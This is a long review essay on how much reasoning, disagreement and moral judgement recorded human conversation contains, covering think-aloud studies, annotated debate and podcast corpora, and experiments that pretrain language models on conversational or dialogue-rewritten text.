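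The model's graphs matched those of human coders somewhat less closely than the human coders' graphs matched each other. Two of the researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 attempts. At that pace, all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken about 816 hours, but the model coded them in under two hours for $74.

Wurgaft and colleagues also gave some of the problems to 60 people who were not asked to speak. The silent players solved 53% of them and the talkers 49%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The talkers took about seven seconds longer on average. Both groups found the same problems hard, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing how they approached the task.

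The transcripts contain information that the final answers do not. Players solved 20% of the problems that required division, against 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed on a division problem never tried dividing. Someone who saw only the wrong answers could not tell whether a player had divided incorrectly or never tried to.

Software checked every 20 seconds whether a player was talking enough and prompted those who weren't, but the researchers still discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the problem. The coding also left out some thoughts. A remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here" guides a player's search, but the graph couldn't represent it because it isn't an operation on particular numbers.

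### Arguing with other people

All this research treats speech as evidence of private thought. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, instead propose that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge whether to believe others' arguments. If so, one would expect people to be one-sided when they produce arguments, since an advocate looks for points in her own favour, and more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. A person reasoning alone then tends to collect support for her first idea. In a group that disagrees and wants the right answer, each member's bias matters less because the others look for flaws in her arguments.

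The claim about evolution is hard to test, but the prediction about groups could be true even if that claim is false. Much of the evidence for the prediction comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

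The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. But the 4 can't break the rule, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave a version of this task to 143 college students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups got it right.

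A larger group is more likely to include somebody who already knows the answer, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, the probability that a group of n includes at least one solver is

1 − 0.91ⁿ

which is about 38% for five people and 43% for six. Even if a solver always convinced the others, then, fewer than half of the groups should have succeeded. The 9% is a rough figure, since it represents only three students, and a much higher true rate would close the gap. Moshman and Geil attribute the result to the discussion itself, in which students built up better arguments together than most of them produced alone.

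Another possibility is that groups follow whoever sounds most certain. A transcript would then record people deferring to each other rather than being persuaded by arguments. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They first gave people working alone an argument against the answer they had chosen, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many people switched to the right answer when the argument supported it, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. The least confident participants were no more likely to switch than the most confident.

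In further experiments, adults and ten-year-olds solved problems alone, then in groups, then alone again on new problems. The member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Many of those convinced could then solve the new problems, so they had learned the argument and not just the answer. This shows that the reasons people exchange in conversation can teach other people to reason. A model trained on transcripts would have to pass the same kind of test, though it may lack much of what people bring to such a conversation.

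These problems have answers that one person can demonstrate to another. On other subjects, a discussion can change people's minds without their noticing. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973) with high-school students who had already given their opinions on busing, the policy of transporting pupils to other schools for racial integration. The researchers put students who agreed with each other into groups of three, then added a fourth student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. When asked to recall their original opinions, they remembered, on average, having opposed it, and no student reported that the discussion had changed their position.

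A recording of such a discussion would contain the arguments that came before the students changed their minds, which is more than the students could report. It would not show whether the arguments or the persistence persuaded them. If a student then said that she had always been against busing, a model trained on the transcript would learn from that claim too.

### Defending a moral verdict

In moral conversation, people often state a verdict first and give reasons only when someone asks for them. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000), in an unpublished but widely cited study, *Moral Dumbfounding*, interviewed students about stories in which someone breaks a taboo and apparently harms nobody. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they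 mentioned the danger of inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded both. Many gave up their reasons and kept the verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

If the students' reasons had produced their verdict, losing those reasons should have weakened it. Haidt and his colleagues conclude that the verdict came from intuition and that the students looked for reasons afterwards. On that view, their talk about inbreeding was not reasoning, because the verdict did not depend on it.

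Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, challenge this interpretation. They found that many people don't believe the story's claim that no harm will result. Someone who thinks, despite the story, that sex between siblings is likely to harm them still has a reason for her verdict. Others condemned the act because it broke a moral rule, which is also a reason, even if it has nothing to do with harm. Once Royzman and his colleagues took both groups into account, hardly anyone held the verdict without a reason.

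What students say in an interview depends a lot on which reasons the interviewer accepts. A student may say "I don't know, it's just wrong" because she has no reason, or because the interviewer has dismissed the one she has. The words are the same in both cases, so a model trained on the interviews would learn that people stop giving reasons without learning why.

Royzman's criticism does not apply to the experiment in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012). Participants rated on a paper survey how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current controversies. The researchers then used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings, so that a person who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have rejected it. When asked to explain their answers, many participants argued coherently for the opposite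 of what they had chosen a few minutes before. Of the participants, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two changes.

Those participants can't have reached their original ratings through the arguments they now gave, which supported the other side. Some may have held no firm view, or may have been persuaded by their own arguments as they spoke, but in either case the arguments wouldn't record how they first decided. The experiment shows that a fluent and sincere defence of a verdict is weak evidence of how the person reached it. It doesn't show that people usually invent their moral explanations, since nobody normally swaps their answers.

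### Three recordings of Joan

Suppose somebody had recorded Joan on several occasions. On Thursday morning she counts the shelf and mutters, "Nine. Eleven to come, so that's two short, and nothing tomorrow either." Of the settings discussed here, thinking aloud gives the most faithful record of one person's reasoning. Joan speaks while the numbers are still in her mind, and she has nobody to persuade. She also mentions tomorrow's empty shelves, which never came up when she argued with Tariq. However, most of the evidence for trusting such records comes from puzzles and arithmetic. Joan's view that a family with nothing has the stronger claim may be so familiar to her that she never puts it into words. People also rarely think aloud unless a researcher asks them to.

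Joan's argument with Tariq records her thinking less completely, but it can also test that thinking. If Tariq says that a third of the families never turn up and Joan hands over the bag, the transcript records a new fact and the change of mind that followed. If she believes him and still refuses, we might suspect that the bags were not her reason. Group problem solving is therefore the best of the three settings for seeing which reasons change a conclusion, at least when the group can check the answer. Here they could check how many families came, but not whose claim was stronger.

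A month later an interviewer asks Joan why she is so strict with people who come back for more. Her answer is the least faithful of the three, because she has to rely on an old memory and explain a general habit instead of one afternoon, and because the interviewer has already assumed that she is strict. She will probably give a sensible argument about fairness. It may even be true of her, but someone who had never met her could have guessed it.

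## Which recordings contain argument, disagreement and moral judgement

People rarely record someone talking to themselves while they work. Large collections of recorded speech come from phone calls, broadcasts and podcasts, usually recorded for reasons unrelated to how people think. To find out how much argument these recordings contain, researchers read transcripts and mark each place where a speaker gives a reason or contradicts somebody. Their counts are direct evidence that transcripts contain reasoning, although what a count means depends on the rules the annotators followed.

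### How annotators mark an argument

Several of the collections below use a method called Inference Anchoring Theory. According to the Centre for Argument Technology's *A Quick Start Guide to Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT)* (2023), researchers have applied it to more than 3.5 million words in fifteen languages. Here is roughly how it would apply to the invented exchange at the food bank.

1. The annotator cuts the transcript into units that each play one part in an argument, and drops connecting words such as "I mean", "But" and "So". Joan's "we've got nine bags left and eleven families still to come" becomes two units.
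2. The annotator rewrites each unit as a sentence that makes sense by itself. "He's hungry" becomes "The man at the door is hungry", and "Not today" becomes "Joan should not give the man a bag today".
3. The annotator links sentences that bear on each other. An inference links a reason to the claim it supports, a conflict links two claims that nobody could coherently hold together, and a rephrase links a claim to a rewording of it. Joan's nine bags and eleven families jointly support "Somebody is already going home with nothing", which in turn supports her refusal. The refusal conflicts with Tariq's "Joan should give the man the bag".
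4. The annotator labels what each speaker was doing. "Yeah, no, I know" counts as agreeing, and "they're not here, are they?" as a question that also makes a claim. If Tariq had asked "Why not?", that would count as a challenge, which is a request for someone's reasons.

Under the guide's rules, annotators add as little implicit material as they can, so they leave out Joan's unstated premise about whose claim is stronger. They draw an arrow from the shortage to the refusal but don't record why the one supports the other.

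Annotators record the arguments that speakers meant to make, including weak and fallacious ones, without judging their quality. If Joan had said that eleven bags were too few for nine families, the annotator would draw the same arrows. A count of inferences therefore measures how often people offer reasons, good or bad.

### Broadcast debate

*Question Time* is a BBC television programme in which members of the public put questions to a panel of five politicians and other public figures. In *QT30*, Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues (2022) annotated 30 episodes from 2020 and 2021, which contain more than 29 hours of talk, about 290,000 words and over 400 speakers. They marked 5,205 inferences, about three per minute, which shows that people do give reasons aloud, at least when they have come to a studio to defend their opinions.

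The speakers respond to each other's reasons much less often. Nearly all the inferences support the speaker's own claims, and only 121 support somebody else's. The annotators also found 976 conflicts, but only 340 are between different speakers, about one every five minutes. In the other 636, a speaker contradicts a statement from their own turn, typically to point out an inconsistency. The journalist Mehdi Hasan, for example, described official guidance that people could safely be returned to Kabul and then called it absurd. Only 200 of the 976 conflicts include a reason for either side. Annotators could match an answer to 899 of the 2,353 questions, and they found just 96 direct challenges in the whole collection.

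These figures probably understate how much the speakers disagreed. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) points out that a human reader would often notice a conflict that the annotation does not record. In a separate collection of analysts' questions to company managers, requests for justification were also rare, but more than 71% of the questions came with a preface that explained why the question was fair or supplied a premise for it. Speakers can use such a preface to object politely.

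*Question Time* seems to offer more examples of people defending positions than revising them. Panellists generally speak for a party or a cause, and it would be unusual for a minister to change her mind on air.

The annotators also disagreed a good deal. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues had a second person repeat the annotation for about a tenth of each transcript. The two versions scored 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement, on a measure that combines agreement about where to divide the text, how the sentences relate and what the speakers were doing. An annotated collection of US presidential debates had scored 0.75 on the same measure. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues attribute the gap to the widely varying experience of their 38 annotators.

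Training annotators further would not remove all of their disagreements. *Disagreement Space in Argument Analysis* (2022) sorts the differences between annotators of *Question Time* into errors, fuzziness and ambiguity. Tariq's last remark, "He is", is ambiguous. One annotator could mark it as a rewording of "he's standing right there", and another as a new reason to put the man ahead of families who are absent. Small differences between the counts for two collections are therefore not worth interpreting.

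### Moral discussion

*The Moral Maze*, on BBC radio, is a more suitable source of moral reasoning. A chair, four panellists and four witnesses discuss the morality of a current issue. According to *QTMM2012c+*, two panellists in each round interrogate a witness who takes the opposite side. The format forces people to answer objections, which *Question Time* panellists can often avoid. The main annotated collection has only five episodes, all from 2012, with just under 40,000 words in total.

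*Quantitative and qualitative analysis of moral foundations in argumentation* (Landowska, Budzyńska and Zhang, 2024) combines *Moral Maze* transcripts with parliamentary debates, presidential debates and two sets of online discussions. Together these contain about 9,000 arguments in 240,000 words. That is roughly twice as many arguments per word as in *Question Time*, though the two projects may have counted arguments differently.

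Landowska and colleagues looked for moral content by matching the arguments against a list of words associated with basic moral concerns such as care and fairness. This method works quickly on large collections, but it depends on people using moral words. A word list would probably miss Joan's "somebody's already going home with nothing", which is the moral core of her argument.

Human readers also have trouble identifying moral judgement. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues had annotators search German political debates, news reports and online discussions for arguments that invoke a moral value to justify a demand. Such arguments were often implicit, and annotators with different ideas of what counts as moralising marked different passages. Estimates of how much moral judgement a collection contains are therefore less reliable than estimates of how many reasons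 it contains.

### Group problem solving

Unlike these programmes, *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) contains discussions of a problem with a right answer, Wason's card puzzle about vowels and even numbers. Small groups discussed the puzzle by typing, so the conversations lack the features specific to speech, but each person submitted an answer before and after the discussion. The collection has 500 groups, 1,579 people and 14,003 messages averaging fewer than nine words each.

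About 31% of the messages contain reasoning. Another 2,048 express agreement and only 111 express disagreement, which is strange because people often started with different answers. The count of disagreements is low partly because the annotators labelled a message that both disagreed and gave a reason as reasoning, so the 111 are mostly disagreements without a reason. People also contradict each other by proposing a different solution, as in "maybe not L?". The annotators agreed with each other more than those of *Question Time* did, with a kappa of 0.71 for these labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But a scheme with five labels is also much simpler than a network of linked claims.

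Because the puzzle has a right answer, we can measure whether talking helped. The share of people with the correct cards rose from 11% to 33%, and 64% of the groups improved on a score that gives partial credit. In 43.8% of the groups where somebody ended with the right answer, nobody had started with it. But when exactly one member started with the right answer, that person convinced somebody else in only 35% of the discussions, far less often than in the face-to-face experiments of Trouche, Sander and Mercier. Persuasion may have been harder because people were typing to strangers for only a few minutes.

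Counting arguments may be a poor way to choose training data, because a conversation can contain plenty of reasoning without correcting anyone's mistakes. Karadzhov and colleagues tried to predict which groups would improve. Predictions based on the proportions of messages with each label, including reasoning, scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features such as the number and length of messages scored 0.65. However, the predictor was a simple one, and groups that found the answer when no member started with it did use somewhat more reasoning than groups in which a member already had it (43.8% of messages against 37.8%).

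Before-and-after answers show whether people changed their minds, and this collection also helps show when. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes a running estimate, updated with every message, of which cards each person currently favours. A researcher can look at what somebody had just read when they switched. For *Question Time*, a researcher would have to guess, since nobody asked the panellists for their opinions again after the programme. The typed discussions in DEBATE also have before-and-after ratings, but these are of controversial claims, where a change of rating isn't necessarily an improvement.

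### Formal debate and court argument

Formal debate is designed to make reasons explicit. *Oxford-style Debates in Telecommunication and Computer Science Education* (Niemiec, 2022) describes the Oxford style, in which speakers for and against a motion take turns, usually of five minutes each. One speaker concentrates on rebutting the other team, another sums up, and opponents may interrupt with questions. The audience or a panel of judges then decides who won. The public debate series Intelligence Squared polls its audience before and after each debate, which gives a measure of how many listeners changed their minds.

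An audience vote on a debate measures persuasion, and an audience can be persuaded of something false. The speakers are also a poor guide to how people reach decisions, because the organisers may have assigned their sides and conceding the motion halfway through would defeat the purpose of the debate.

Court argument has the same weakness, because lawyers argue for whoever hired them. But in appeal hearings, judges interrupt to ask what would follow if a fact were different, which is close to the test that separated Joan from her imitator. The court later announces a decision, usually with written reasons, so a model's prediction of the decision can be checked. A correct prediction doesn't show that the decision was right, which lawyers may still dispute decades later.

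### Casual talk and podcasts

The largest collections of ordinary conversation were made for purposes other than studying argument. The US Linguistic Data Consortium built the Fisher collection to train speech-recognition software. *Fisher English Training Part 2, Transcripts* (Cieri, Graff and colleagues, 2005) lists 11,699 telephone calls between nearly 12,000 people, totalling about 1,960 hours. Software paired people who typically didn't know each other and gave them a topic for a ten-minute call. The published transcripts mark who spoke and when, but they don't mark which speakers gave reasons.

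*The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,656 video calls between strangers, recorded in 2020. The calls involved 1,456 participants and total 850 hours and more than seven million words. The researchers told participants to talk about anything, as if they had just met at a social event, and measured pauses, facial expressions and how much people enjoyed the conversation. Strangers who are getting to know each other have good reason to avoid an argument, so probably few of them pressed a disagreement for half an hour, but someone would need to annotate the transcripts for disagreement to confirm this.

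Podcasts are the obvious source of long recordings in large numbers. In *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024) tried to gather every English-language podcast episode from May and June 2020 that was still publicly available, and collected 1.1 million transcripts containing 6.6 billion words. They separated the voices in a random third of the episodes and found that 37% of those had only one speaker. The most common category was religion, and the vast majority of its episodes were recorded Christian sermons.

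A sermon may contain a great deal of moral reasoning, but no one replies to the speaker. A developer who buys a million hours of podcasts to get examples of disagreement will first need to find the parts where people disagree.

### What writers spell out and what live talk adds

People also argue in writing, and written arguments are easier to collect. The Internet Argument Corpus has about 390,000 forum posts and 73 million words of political debate, some of it labelled for stance, agreement and sarcasm, according to its web page, *Updated Corpus*. This is about 250 times as many words as the annotated episodes of *Question Time*. *Argument Collapse* (2026) uses more polished writing, essays that the *New York Times* invited from people with different opinions on the same question. Their median length is 352 words.

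People who write for strangers have to explain what a dispute is about, because readers can't see the situation or ask questions about it. Writers can also delete a bad argument before anybody reads it. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and publicly credit the replies that changed their minds. Speakers seldom announce a change of mind so clearly. Karadzhov and colleagues note that forum discussions have no objective measure of success, so a credited reply was persuasive but not necessarily correct.

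In live conversation, a listener can ask for whatever is missing. Budzynska, Janier and colleagues, who worked on *Moral Maze* transcripts, give an example in which Bob makes a claim, Wilma asks him why, and Bob makes a second claim. The second claim would be just another assertion on its own, but as an answer to Wilma it is a reason for the first. If Tariq had asked Joan why the absent families should come before the man at the door, she would have had to state the premise that annotators weren't allowed to add.

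Listeners can also prompt a repair, in which a speaker rewords something unclear, and opponents can draw out a concession. In one *Question Time* episode, an audience member asked whether pledges at a climate summit were a glimmer of hope or "more blah blah blah" without Russia, India and China. Paul Polman, a businessman on the panel, agreed that the question was pertinent and that those countries were needed, then argued that things were a little better than it implied. Joan also concedes a point when she says "Yeah, no, I know. But". Concessions show which of the other side's points a speaker accepts, and therefore what the two sides disagree about. Essayists can leave them out because no opponent is there to press for them.

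Live exchange can bring out reasoning that writing leaves unstated, but people don't ask for it often enough. Even *Question Time*, a programme whose purpose is to make public figures justify themselves, has only 96 challenges in 29 hours, or about one every 18 minutes.

### What the transcript and the editor leave out

A plain transcript records what people said but loses most of how they said it. Researchers who study conversation in detail use a fuller notation. The transcripts in *The effect of gesture expressivity on emotional resonance in storytelling interaction*, for example, mark features such as overlapping speech, pauses, laughter, and changes of speed, loudness and pitch. Any of these might show whether "Yeah, no, I know" expresses sympathy or impatience.

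Transcripts can miss the silent signals that people use in conversation. *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* describes cases in which a listener silently raised or furrowed their eyebrows and the speaker seemed to treat this as a request to clarify. In a transcript, the speaker would just appear to repeat herself. Transcripts also leave out the speakers' shared surroundings. A reader of "He's standing right there" learns that there is a man, but Joan and Tariq can see how thin he is and whether he has children with him.

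For reasoning, the most damaging loss may be the record of who said what. Whisper, the speech-recognition program that Litterer and colleagues used, doesn't distinguish between speakers. They ran a second program to separate the voices, but had enough computing power to do so for only 370,000 of the 1.1 million episodes. Television captions have similar faults. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) draws on captions from 2010 to 2024, but many programmes were unusable because their captions left out the mark for a change of speaker or gave hosts and guests the same label.

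Cheap transcription by hand can lose the punctuation too. Cieri, Miller and Walker (2004), in *The Fisher Corpus*, explain that careful transcription takes about 20 hours of work per hour of talk for each side of a call. They chose faster methods that took six hours in all, and in one of these the transcribers made no special effort over capitals or punctuation. The results were as good as careful transcripts for training speech recognition, where only the words matter. For an argument, the end of the food-bank exchange would come out like this:

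> okay but they're not here are they he is no sorry not today

This text merges Tariq's objection and Joan's refusal into one person's remark. A model trained on it would learn from an example of somebody arguing for the man at the door and then turning him away for no reason.

A producer who tightens an interview will tend to cut hesitations, repeated points and lines of argument that led to no conclusion, which are often where the speaker tried a reason and gave it up. The producer may also cut the interviewer's questions, which in Bob and Wilma's dialogue would leave two claims with nothing to connect them. Editing makes a recording more pleasant to listen to, but it also makes the speaker's thinking seem more direct than it was.

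### How much text a million hours would give

At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk is 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens, so a million hours is about 12 billion tokens. The assumed speed is reasonable, since the CANDOR calls average about 137 words a minute and *Question Time* about 167.

The twelve billion tokens in a million hours of talk are few by the standards of pretraining. Alibaba reports that it pretrained Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A million hours of talk would be about 0.03% of that, and matching the full amount would take three billion hours. The 6.6 billion words of podcasts that Litterer and colleagues collected are about 9 billion tokens. A full year of podcasts at the same rate would be about 53 billion tokens, or 0.15% of Qwen3's training text.

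Recorded speech therefore can't replace written text in pretraining. To have much effect there, it must be unusually informative for its size or be repeated many times. Fine-tuning needs far less text. A million hours of talk as argumentative as *Question Time* would contain nearly 12 million conflicts between speakers, and even a small fraction of those would be a large fine-tuning set.

Someone would have to find them, though, and annotating by hand would be too slow at this scale. *Piloting argument technology with the BBC* puts the time to analyse a single *Moral Maze* programme at about two weeks for one researcher. Karadzhov and colleagues automated part of the work on their card-puzzle chats by training a classifier to label each message as prompting discussion, contributing to it or doing neither. It was right 87% of the time, but only 71% of the time on groups who were looking for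 deepfakes. Current language models may well do better, but they would still need checking against human annotators, who don't fully agree among themselves.

### How the kinds of recording compare

The ratings below are judgements based on how each kind of conversation comes about and, except for formal debate, court argument and casual talk, on the counts above. The kinds most useful for testing whether a model has learned reasoning come first, so recordings with an outcome to check tend to rank higher.

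| Kind of recording | Explicit reasons | Real disagreement | Moral content | Outcome that can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group problem solving | High | Medium: people start with different answers but rarely object outright | Low | High: the puzzle has a right answer |
| Court argument | High | High between the parties, though lawyers are paid to disagree | Medium | Medium: the decision is known, its correctness is not |
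| Moral discussion | High | High | High | Low |
| Formal debate | High | Medium: speakers may not have chosen their side | Depends on the motion | Medium: a vote measures persuasion |
| Broadcast debate | High | Medium: about one conflict between speakers every five minutes | Medium | Low |
| Podcasts | Varies widely | Low to medium: over a third have one speaker | High in sermons, otherwise varied | Low |
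| Casual talk between strangers | Probably low | Probably low | Probably low | Low |

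## Pretraining experiments that vary the share and kind of conversational text

The web contains some conversation, and developers can change how much of it they include in a model's pretraining data. If they keep the total amount of text the same, any change in the model's scores comes from replacing other text with conversation. Such experiments directly test the claim that models learn more from conversation than from the same amount of other text, provided that the scores measure reasoning.

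### More conversation from the web

Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, and reported it in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. They started from RedPajama, a public collection of mostly web text. GPT-4o classed less than 2.7% of 10,000 random examples from it as conversational. For the experiment, they used a classifier that sorts web pages by format and counted four formats as conversation: audio transcripts, customer support, FAQs, and question-and-answer forums. These made up 3.67% of the collection.

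They then trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. With the usual 3.67% of conversation, average accuracy was 43.2%. It rose to 43.5% with 10% conversation, 44.0% with 20% and 44.1% with 50%. At 12,000 tokens an hour, the conversation in the 50% mix is equivalent to about 830,000 hours of talk, but accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points higher than with the usual mix, compared with 0.8 points higher for the 20% mix.

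The accuracy is an average over 14 multiple-choice benchmarks. Four consist of science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ and OpenBookQA), three test reading comprehension (BoolQ and two levels of RACE), and six test common sense (COPA, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande). The last, MMLU, covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

This is weak evidence about reasoning. The model never writes out any steps, because the researchers score it by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Models this small are also poor at the harder tests. Even after a trillion tokens of RedPajama, fifty times as many as in this experiment, a model of the same size got 31.5% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%.

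The gain may also come from form alone. Each test question followed five solved examples, so the prompt resembled a forum or a list of frequently asked questions. Maini and colleagues attribute the result to matching the style of the training text to the style of use. Only one of their four formats, audio transcripts, comes from speech.

The classifier came from *Organize the Web* (Wettig et al., 2025), which varied the whole mix of page formats. A mix chosen by an automatic method raised a small model's average on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 53.4%. Scores rose by 3.6 points on both ARC Easy and OpenBookQA, by 3.4 on HellaSwag, and by only 0.8 on WinoGrande. They fell by 2.5 on Social IQa, which tests reasoning about what people do and how others are affected. Changing the mix of topics instead gave an average of 53.7%, and changing both gave 54.6%. Format therefore matters about as much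 as topic on these tests. But several formats changed at once, so no particular gain can be attributed to audio transcripts or forums.

### Short, popular posts

A change of format can also do harm. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four models on posts from Twitter (now X). One set contained popular posts of fewer than 30 tokens, each with more than 500 likes, replies and reposts. The comparison set contained posts of more than 100 tokens that nobody had responded to. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, equivalent to only 100 hours of talk.

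One of the models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, originally scored 77.2% on ARC Challenge when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It scored 72.1% after training on the long, ignored posts and 57.2% after training on the short, popular ones. When it answered directly, those two scores were closer, at 46.2% and 41.6%. Xing and colleagues found that the models had begun to cut their written reasoning short or skip it. Further training on instructions and on cleaner text repaired only part of the damage.

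This experiment shows that a small amount of text can change how much reasoning a model writes down, but not that the short turns in transcripts would have this effect. Each post in the experiment stands alone, while a turn in a conversation usually responds to the one before it, and hundreds of short turns make one long text. The two sets of posts also differed in popularity, which was a better indicator of the harm than length.

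### Mathematics rewritten as dialogue

Conversations on the web differ from other pages in subject as well as form. One way to control for subject is to rewrite a text as a conversation. In *MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages with 14.7 billion tokens. They gave Llama 3 70B Instruct passages of 500 tokens and one of seven prompts, each describing a different kind of conversation. In every prompt, they told the model to stay faithful to the passage and add no new information.

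The researchers then continued pretraining a 7B model, already trained on 700 billion tokens, for another 50 billion. About two thirds of the new text was mathematical, either the original pages or the synthetic dialogue, and the rest was the same in every run. They tested the model straight after this training, whereas other researchers have used dialogue to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The table gives results for a 4-billion-token subset of OpenWebMath. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems.

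| Version of the text | What the speakers do | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | | 13.0% | 45.9% |
| Plain rewording | | 11.7% | 46.2% |
| Two professors | Discuss the passage | 13.5% | 45.3% |
| Layman and expert | The expert presents the passage and answers the layman's questions | 17.7% | 48.9% |
| Interview | An interviewer questions a specialist | 20.9% | 47.0% |
| Two students | Work on an assignment together | 21.3% | 48.8% |
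| Teacher and student | The teacher resolves the student's questions step by step | 22.7% | 47.9% |
| Debate | Exchange arguments and counterarguments | 24.0% | 47.6% |
| Problem solving | Analyse a problem and suggest solutions | 24.7% | 47.7% |
| All seven types | | 26.4% | 50.2% |

A model trained on all seven types together scored 4.30 percentage points higher on MMLU than one trained on the original pages. It gained an average of 6.29 points on three mathematical tests: 13.4 on GSM8K, 3.1 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and only 2.3 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Dialogue made no consistent difference on four programming tests, and the interviews made the model worse. Akter and colleagues suggest that conversation breaks code into pieces and makes its sequence harder to follow.

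Part of the gain comes from having more distinct text. Every run used 33 billion tokens of mathematics from its source, so training on the original pages meant repeating the 4-billion-token subset about eight times. The seven types of conversation together came to 43 billion tokens, so training on them required no repetition. With the full OpenWebMath collection, which needed much less repetition than the subset, the advantage of dialogue shrank. For conversations between two students, the gain on MMLU fell from 2.9 points on the subset to 0.4 on the full collection. The gain on GSM8K fell less, from 8.3 points to 6.8.

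Dialogue therefore seems to have helped more with multi-step arithmetic than with knowledge. Conversations between two students produced a similar gain when the researchers trained an 8B model from scratch, raising its GSM8K score from 4.8% to 10.8%. These models are weak by 2026 standards, and the experiments do not show whether a model that can already solve school mathematics would benefit.

### Why the two professors taught so little

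Training on the conversations between professors gave barely better results on GSM8K than training on the original pages, and slightly worse results on MMLU. Akter and colleagues read some of the conversations and concluded that the professors had nothing to explain, because each assumed that the other already understood. These conversations also repeated more of the original wording than any other type.

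In one example, 100 kg of an alloy that is one quarter tin is mixed with x kg of another that is three fifths tin. The problem is to find which values of x leave the mixture between 40% and 50% tin. The professors state the quantities correctly, agree that the range of x is the key question, and read out the four possible answers. Then they settle on 80 to 240 kg without doing the calculation. The proportion of tin in the mixture is

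(25 + 0.6x) / (100 + x)

which equals 0.4 when x is 75 and 0.5 when x is 250, so the right answer was 75 to 250 kg. This conversation has the tone of an expert discussion, but it skips the reasoning and gets the answer wrong. Automatic checks by a language model would not necessarily have caught it. When the rewriting model graded 140,000 conversations, it rated about 96% of them as high quality, and the researchers gave up on using its grades as a filter.

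The two students' conversations raised the GSM8K score by 8.3 points, but the professors' raised it by only 0.5. Length cannot explain the difference, because both types of conversation averaged 452 tokens. The prompts differed only in who was talking and in the mention of an assignment.

Akter and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps in the speakers' knowledge. The two students are equals, but they count as having an implicit gap because neither knows the answer and they have to work it out together. The expert and the layman have the widest gap, yet on GSM8K their conversations helped the least of the six types that worked. A simpler possible explanation is that the students have an assignment to finish, while the professors are only asked to discuss a passage. Professors with a problem to solve might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include any.

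Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, studied gaps in knowledge more directly, using movements on a grid instead of language. An agent has to reach a goal by the route with the smallest total penalty, and some squares carry a heavy one. An expert knows where these squares are and goes around them, while a novice doesn't know and walks straight through. In the interaction data, an expert takes over once the novice has spent two moves in a row on penalty squares. The researchers trained small transformers on records of either experts alone or these corrected novices, then had the models produce routes between new starting points and goals.

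Models trained only on expert examples learned to avoid the penalty squares, but failed when they had to start on one, because no expert had ever been there. Models whose training included corrections could often find a way out, but they also copied the novice's habit of moving onto penalty squares.

Labeling each move as a novice's or an expert's largely fixed this. With only 500 expert routes among 100,000 records, models trained with labels produced the best route about 30% of the time when asked for an expert's move, while models trained without labels almost never did. When experts were this scarce, records of corrected novices were also more useful than records of uncorrected ones.

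If language models learn from conversation in a similar way, transcripts that contain mistakes and corrections could teach them things that polished explanations leave out. Transcripts that lose track of who said what, as many automatic ones do, would then be less useful. But the labels in this experiment showed who was right, whereas naming Joan and Tariq in a transcript doesn't show which of them is the expert on the food bank.

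### Whether the gain comes from dialogue or from explanation

A much stronger model than the one in training wrote MIND's synthetic dialogue, so the weaker model may simply have learned from the stronger one's mathematics. Akter and colleagues checked this by using Llama 3 8B Instruct to generate the problem-solving conversations instead of the 70B model. The model trained on the 8B model's conversations scored 22.4% on GSM8K, compared with 24.7% for the 70B version and 13.0% for the original pages, so about four fifths of the gain remained. This makes the rewriter's size look less important, but its knowledge could still explain the gain, because even the 8B model may have been better at mathematics than the model in training. The researchers accept that all text written by a language model passes on some of that model's knowledge.

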